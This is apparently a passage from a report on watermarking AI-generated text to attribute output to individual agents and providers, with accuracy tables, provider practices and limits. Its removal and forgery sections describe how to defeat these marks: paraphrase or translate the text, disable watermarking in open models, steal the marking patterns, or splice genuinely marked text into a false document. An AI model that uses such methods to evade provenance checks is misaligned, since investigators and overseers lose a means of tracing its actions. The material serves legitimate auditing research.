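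| Method | Tokens credited to the right agent | Similarity between the recovered and true order of agents (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini reads the text and guesses | 19–32% | Not measured |
| Statistical model that compares writing with examples from each agent | 73–77% | 0.78–0.83 |
| Green-list watermark with a key for each agent | 79–83% | 0.40–0.62 |
| Nian and colleagues' method | 82–87% | 0.91–0.95 |

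Most of the accuracy comes from giving each agent its own key, since an ordinary green-list watermark comes within a few points of the new method. The new method has a larger advantage in recovering the order of the agents. It would still misattribute roughly 130 to 180 tokens in a 1,000-token document.

The recovered order shows only whose text follows whose. Agents may have exchanged messages that never reached the document, and text from agents that worked at the same time still appears in sequence. The method therefore can't establish which agent instructed another.

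Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help to explain failures. They used Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people have identified the agent responsible. With names in the transcript, a Llama model picked the right agent in 35 to 54% of runs, depending on how it searched. Without names, it was right in only 0 to 4%, because the transcript no longer contained a name to give. Names recovered from the watermark raised this to between 22% and 24%, which still left the answer wrong in about three quarters of the runs.

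### What editing does to the attribution

The team edited documents from four-agent chains and measured the relative fall in token accuracy:

| Edit | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing a quarter of the text | 0.6% |
| Translating into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text | 5.6% |

The method would probably perform worse in a real investigation than these figures suggest, because the auditor in these tests knew the true boundaries between segments and none of the edits was meant to defeat it. In a separate test, replacing private details such as names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference.

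The method is poorly suited to finding inserted text, because it credits every segment to one of the registered agents. If a person or a relay added a paragraph, the auditor would attribute it to whichever agent scored highest. A minimum score could allow the answer "none of these", but the study doesn't test one. Short insertions are also a problem, because a 20-token command would fill less than a third of a window. Shorter windows don't solve this, since accuracy fell from 86% to about 81% with 16-token windows.

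The study assumes honest agents that apply their own marks, and it leaves deliberate removal and forgery out of scope.

### Which providers watermark text

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. The marking applies worldwide, including in Claude Code and through the large cloud services. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the caller changes sampling settings such as the temperature.

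OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU with its own method, textGrain, which API customers anywhere can turn on. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that the EU rollout would also cover Codex. In textGrain, the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model makes a fresh random choice from that set. This keeps repeated answers varied, but *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that it makes detection more difficult. In OpenAI's tests, with false alarms at 1%, the share of marked texts detected ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the mark in languages with low rates.

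About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content by August 2026, but a signature doesn't show that a provider already watermarks its text. OpenAI points out that the code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens. Someone investigating a coding agent would often most want to trace these outputs.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that a detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude summarises a person's messages, the summary can carry the mark even though the ideas are the person's. The mark also contains nothing about the customer or the conversation, so it can't separate two Claude subagents the way Nian and colleagues' keys separate agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly objects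 that identifying the model doesn't identify the account, since many customers run their agents on the same model.

### Removal

Paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens a watermark, and translation can remove it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri state in *Watermarking* (2026) that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The theoretical result that Nemecek and colleagues describe assumes an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality. An agent with access to another capable model can probably do both.

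Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark, and that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. The point about rewrites is reasonable for labelling essays but doesn't help an investigator, because a harmful plan has the same origin after someone rewords it. Anyone who runs an open model can also switch off the watermarking software. *OpenStamp* (2026) addresses this by building the watermark into the model's weights, and reports that the watermark withstands paraphrasing and further training better than earlier methods.

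A missing watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't write a text, because detection often fails even without an attack. Suppose an investigator thinks a 200-token passage is equally likely to have come from a person or from a model that watermarks its output. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, finding the watermark would raise the probability that the model wrote the passage from 50% to 97.5%, while not finding it would lower that probability only to 38%.

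### Forgery

Someone who learns a watermark's pattern can write text that appears to come from the model. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that in one variant, the list of preferred words never changes, so the list itself is the secret key. A forger who learned it could write a false confession using mostly preferred words. Changing the preferred words with the context makes the pattern harder to learn, although researchers described ways of "stealing" watermarks in 2024.

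An audit by Desyatirikov (2026), *Watermark Claims Under Test*, shows some of the difficulty. It tried to determine whether Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark without having the key. In the test, the model writes a given text and then chooses one of four words. A watermark should push that choice in the same direction whenever the preceding tokens are the same. A published version of the test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations.

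Desyatirikov then used 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. Changing that digit shifted the share of Fable's answers that named a particular fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The planned analysis still gave a verdict of "inconclusive", because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. After Anthropic added a watermark to one of these two models, Sonnet 5, its shift grew from 12 to 47 points and closely followed Fable's pattern. The other, Haiku 4.5, showed no comparable change.

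Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation. If the models share keys, the watermark couldn't show that a relay had replaced one Claude model with another. The audit is only weak evidence that forgery is difficult, because Desyatirikov did not try to recover the keys.

A forger may not need the pattern. They could have Claude write an incriminating passage in another conversation, then paste it into the disputed document with its genuine watermark. They could also edit a watermarked passage. Adding "not" to a sentence in the 200-token passage above would reverse the sentence's meaning and leave z above 5. Because a watermark tolerates small edits, it is harder to remove but can't prove that the text is unaltered.

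### Secret keys

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict who can use their text detectors. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to some companies that need it to comply with EU law. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions, so a company investigating its own agent would not normally qualify.

Anyone with the secret key can produce marked text as well as detect it, as with a message authentication code. In a dispute with the provider, its detector's result therefore convinces only people who trust the provider. Delbianco and colleagues propose signed detector reports, which would make it harder for a provider to change the result later but wouldn't show that it was right. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release the detector's scores and error rates, and accredited auditors to examine how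 providers manage their keys. They also describe watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can create. These would let outsiders test a passage themselves, but not tell which run it came from.
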